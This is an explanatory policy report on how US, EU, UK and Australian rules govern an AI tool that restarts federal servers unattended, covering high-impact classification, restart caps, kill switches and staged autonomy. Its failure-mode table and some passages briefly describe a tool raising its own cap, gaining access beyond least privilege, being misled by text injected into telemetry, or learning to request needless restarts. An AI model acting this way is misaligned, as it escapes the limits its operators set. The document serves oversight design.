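The main US rules on federal agencies' own use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), an OMB memo usually called M-25-21. Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include access to critical government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

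The agency must first establish whether the tool is AI. The memo excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, such as a script that restarts any server above 90% memory use. A model that learns each server's normal behaviour counts as AI, however simple it is. A script that keeps restarting a server with a memory leak may be more dangerous than such a model, yet only the security rules would apply to the script. The memo also excludes AI used as a component of a national security system.

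When the tool restarts servers on its own, its output is the only basis for the action. Requiring human approval would not necessarily keep the tool from being high-impact, because under the memo AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The Executive Office of the President also counts risks that arise when an AI application "silently declines to take an action", which fairly describes a missed detection.

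The answer then depends on what the servers do.

| What the servers run | High-impact? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training videos for staff | Probably not | An outage is an inconvenience |
| Benefits applications | Depends on how much the tool can disrupt | One restart hardly matters, but 40 at once would cut people off from a critical service |
| Emergency calls or air traffic control | Presumed yes | The memo lists safety-critical functions of emergency services and of systems that control physical transit |

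The memo's list of presumed high-impact uses also includes the "ability to apply for" critical federal benefits. A tool that can take the application site offline arguably fits that wording, though it was probably meant to cover AI that screens applicants. If the agency disagrees that the tool is high-impact, an official has to tell its chief AI officer in writing, and the agency has to publish a summary of the decision and its reasons.

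A limit on the tool can reduce the possible harm. Suppose the 40 servers normally run at 75% of capacity. If k of them are restarting at the same time, each of the others carries

75% × 40 ÷ (40 − k)

The load on the remaining servers is about 79% when two are restarting and 100% when ten are, so an eleventh simultaneous restart would overload the site. A cap of two therefore gives the agency a much better argument that the tool isn't high-impact, but only if separate software enforces the cap. If the tool can change the cap itself, the agency should assume that it can restart every server at once.

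### Duties for high-impact AI

If the tool is high-impact, the agency has to follow seven minimum practices.

| Practice | For the restart tool |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Replay past incidents, and if the vendor won't share the model, send it test data and observe the output |
| Impact assessment | Compare the tool with restarts by hand, and have a colleague who didn't develop it review the case |
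| Ongoing monitoring | Look for changes in the model, the site's software and its traffic |
| Training | Teach engineers to recognise a harmful restart |
| Human oversight | Give engineers a separate switch that removes the tool's permission |
| Appeals | Extend the deadline for an applicant who lost a half-finished form in a restart |
| Feedback | Let applicants and engineers report problems |

The appeals duty shows that OMB was thinking mainly of decisions about people. Nobody will appeal a server restart itself, but an applicant might reasonably appeal if the restart made them miss a deadline. The agency could check that claim only if it could match the applicant's session to the restart log.

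Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for high-impact AI. An agency must safely stop using any high-impact function that doesn't comply. For the restart tool, stopping safely means returning the work to engineers, so the agency needs enough people who still know how to do it.

Agencies can avoid the minimum practices through a pilot exemption or a waiver. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. A canary deployment on four servers would probably qualify. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The waiver needs a written risk assessment of the particular system and a new certification every year. The agency must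 report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

### NIST's guidance on AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. For the restart tool, governing means deciding who is responsible, mapping means finding out what depends on the servers, and measuring means testing the tool before and during use. Managing includes being able to deactivate AI that no longer performs as intended. NIST was revising the framework in December 2025.

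Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) adapt NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI in the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a more specific document that is still a draft. They recommend using human approval or policy-based checks to control any network changes that AI makes. They also suggest defining in advance what would trigger the rollback of an AI component, preserving its inputs, outputs and chain of decisions, and logging AI traffic separately so that investigators can tell whether a person or an AI system acted.

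These suggestions are useful, but the phrase "human approval or policy-based checks" covers both L3 and L4. The agency could follow the profile by approving each restart or by writing a policy that allows all restarts. Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still listed the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments" in November.

The "SI" in the new name stands for "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order on 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now, so the change shouldn't affect whether the restart tool counts as high-impact.

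NIST is also writing control overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to particular kinds of AI. In a January outline, NIST (2026) describes a use close to AIOps, in which AI analyses monitoring data, predicts failures and creates work orders for maintenance. Possible controls include separate test environments, fail-safe procedures, input validation and alarms for a data centre's temperature and humidity. Because this AI only requests maintenance, the example does not cover the risks of automatic repair.

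Under the outline, organisations should also update the model based on which maintenance was actually needed. Once maintenance is done, it is hard to tell whether it was needed, and a model that treats every restart as necessary will learn to request more of them.

NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by June 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), a page last updated on 20 October, still lists the January outline as the newest document. The volume on agents is planned last, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Even then, NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of its suggestions as they like. An agency that gives an agent restart permission in December 2026 therefore has to choose its own controls.

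### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses a narrower test than M-25-21. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services and data centres. According to the Act's introductory text, such a component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure or people's health, safety and property. The text gives fire alarm control systems in cloud computing centres as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

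A tool that keeps a benefits site responsive probably falls outside that definition, even if a US agency would have to treat the same tool as high-impact. AI that shuts down overheating equipment in a data centre could fall within it. Because one product might do both jobs, a European agency would need to check what each function protects.

If the tool is high-risk, Article 14 of the Act requires a design that lets people oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it safely. The article explicitly mentions automation bias, and overseers should remain aware of it. Bono's experiment with security analysts suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

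The organisation using the tool must also assign competent people to oversee it, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. The US logging memo specifies 30 months, and a slow leak could continue for more than six months. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a European agency could introduce the tool now without having to meet them yet.

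The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, applies whether or not a tool uses AI. It requires central government bodies, as well as sectors such as energy and digital infrastructure, to manage security risks and handle incidents. They must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If unnecessary restarts took down an important public service, the agency might have to start reporting before it knew that its own tool had caused the outage.

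A 2024 regulation under NIS2 sets more detailed rules for cloud providers, data centres and some other digital companies. They should automate monitoring where feasible and minimise both false positives and false negatives. These two goals conflict for any one detector, but the regulation gives no figures for either. It also requires providers to make their monitoring redundant and to check its availability independently of the systems being monitored. This requirement is more useful because it addresses common-mode failure, and other governments could copy it.

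### The United Kingdom and Australia

Britain's GovAssure scheme, which began in 2023, assesses the systems behind a department's essential services. The department first assesses itself against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework. An independent reviewer then checks the answers, and the department agrees an improvement plan. M-25-21 also requires an independent review, but the reviewer works for the same agency.

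The British framework describes outcomes and lets departments choose how to achieve them. For security monitoring, a reviewer would ask whether useful logs reach the people who watch for attacks and whether those people can act on them. These questions would probably expose a protection tool left in observation mode. But the scheme is not designed to approve individual AI tools, so a department could do well in the review without showing that its restart tool picks the right servers.

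Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, whose second version took effect in December 2025, is closer to M-25-21. Agencies must name accountable officials, keep an internal register of AI uses that meet certain risk criteria, and assess the impact of those uses. During an outage, an engineer could use the register to look up which tools can restart a server and who is responsible for each. But the risk criteria could leave out an AIOps tool that seems unlikely to affect the public.

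### From advice to unattended restarts

None of these rules gives a full sequence of steps for increasing a tool's authority. A US agency could build one by combining the ATO, the logging memo, M-25-21 and NIST's draft profile.

| Stage | Evidence needed | Approval | Logs | Rollback test | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Replays in which the tool finds the leaking servers | The ATO official accepts read-only access | Each proposal, stored before engineers see it | Ordinary alerts continue with the tool off | It misses faults that engineers find |
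| Restart after approval (L3) | About 300 correct proposals in a row | The ATO official accepts the new permission | Who approved or rejected each restart, and why | On a copy of the site, traffic moves and the server returns | Engineers reject a growing share of proposals |
| Unasked restarts on four servers | Approved restarts made the site faster | The chief AI officer certifies the pilot | Readings, score, model version, command and result | Engineers remove the permission within a minute | Any restart outside the four servers |
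| Unasked restarts on all 40 | The four servers did better than similar ones | An official signs the full impact assessment | The same, for 30 months | Repeat the drill each quarter and after each model change | Too many unnecessary restarts, or an unannounced model change |

At 60 restarts a month, the agency would need five months to collect 300 proposals, which may seem excessive for a routine repair. The agency could reasonably accept a weaker test if separate software enforced the cap of two simultaneous restarts, because each mistake would then do little harm. It should require a stricter test for a tool that can also change database settings.

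An agency needs to define "too many unnecessary restarts" as a number, or officials will argue about it after something has gone wrong. Suppose the agency can tolerate 5% of restarts being unnecessary, an average of three a month. Its engineers review every restart, and the agency withdraws the tool's L4 permission if they find eight or more unnecessary ones in a month.

| True share of unnecessary restarts | Average per month | Chance of eight or more |
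|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 1% |
| 15% | 9 | 70% |

If the restarts are independent, this rule would withdraw a tool about once every eight years even though it still performed as expected. If a tool's error rate tripled, the rule would catch it within the first month about 70% of the time. A limit of five would catch the deterioration sooner but also withdraw good tools much more often.

When its permission is withdrawn, the tool can return to L3 and keep proposing restarts while engineers investigate, instead of being switched off. Separate software should remove the permission automatically when the tool crosses a firm limit, because a fault can spread within minutes, too fast for a committee that meets monthly to stop it.

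The approval should also have an expiry date, so that the restarts don't become a permanent substitute for fixing the memory leak. A 2025 update to SP 800-53 added a control on finding the root causes of failures. The agency could use that control to require a named engineer to work on the leak, and make renewal of the approval depend on progress.

### Failure modes and controls

The table matches the main failure modes to the rule or control that comes closest to addressing each one.

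| Failure mode | Closest control | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms outnumber real faults | The EU's monitoring rules for digital providers | No target for precision or for alerts per engineer |
| No alert for a real fault | Log review (AU-6) | No duty to sample quiet periods for ordinary faults |
| Users have problems that the monitor doesn't detect (gray failure) | Public feedback under M-25-21 | No duty to measure the service as users experience it |
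| Normal behaviour changes (concept drift) | Ongoing monitoring under M-25-21 | No fixed test after each retraining |
| One fault disables the service and its monitor | The EU's independent checks on monitoring | Applies to certain digital providers, not to every agency |
| A repair spreads or prolongs an overload | Impact analysis (CM-4) | No standard limit on simultaneous repairs |
| Wrong diagnosis | Testing under M-25-21 | No minimum accuracy, and only high-impact AI must comply |
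| A reviewer accepts a wrong answer | Article 14 of the AI Act | No test of how many errors reviewers catch |
| The tool does more than its owners intended | Least privilege (AC-6) | Fails if the tool can find another password or key |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | The logging memo, M-21-31 | Doesn't ask for model versions or scores |
| Text in the telemetry misleads an agent | Input validation in NIST's outline | Still a draft, with the volume on agents to come last |

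The rules are stricter about who may do what than about whether the tool is right. A single national accuracy figure would make little sense, because an unnecessary restart matters far more on an emergency line than on a site for training videos. But the official who signs the ATO can attach conditions to it, including figures for missed faults, unnecessary restarts and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

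### The paperwork objection

An agency can complete every form and still have a tool that doesn't work. An inventory of safeguards would have listed the Commerce Department's laptop protection as installed, even though part of it was still in observation mode. Filling out forms also takes time that engineers could spend testing the tool.

Agencies also have a lot of room to interpret the rules. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among its presumed high-impact uses, which need more scrutiny. But the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, advised in August 2026 that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is likely to fall outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office may have a valid argument, since AI that only supports an evaluation might not be a "principal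 basis" for the decision. An agency could make the same argument for a restart tool by having an engineer approve each restart, even if the engineer doesn't review it.

Agencies can also avoid requirements through waivers. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI directive, even for prohibited uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that experts are alarmed. Chief AI officers also have a built-in conflict under the M-25-21 memo, because they must promote AI and can waive the safeguards on it.

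FedRAMP accepts much of the criticism and has changed its rules in response. Providers used to file plans for fixing known weaknesses, but the programme found that they mostly used these plans to accept the weaknesses for long periods. It now requires a plain list of accepted weaknesses instead. Providers must also replace Word and Excel documents with machine-readable data, drawn automatically from live systems where possible. FedRAMP also requires assessors to check processes and outcomes, not just review static documents.

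Under the new rules, a provider that neglects ongoing certification will lose its certification. FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* proposed that assessors treat gaps in continuous monitoring as high-impact findings. Elevate, a consultancy, expects new vulnerability rules to become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with revocation for services that still don't comply after 7 March 2027. It is too early to know how strictly FedRAMP will enforce any of this.

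Live data is harder to fake than a written plan, but it can still measure the wrong thing, as with the restarts that always count as successful because memory use falls. Paperwork also has some value. After the Kiro disruption, for example, a signed record of what the agent was allowed to do, and who had agreed to it, would have left less to dispute about the cause.

An agency should tie each document to a test that the tool or the team can fail. The form that describes the kill switch could include the date of the last drill and how many seconds engineers took to remove the tool's permission. The training record could show how many deliberately wrong restart proposals each engineer rejected. If the agency cannot fill in those fields, the official asked to sign has a good reason to refuse.
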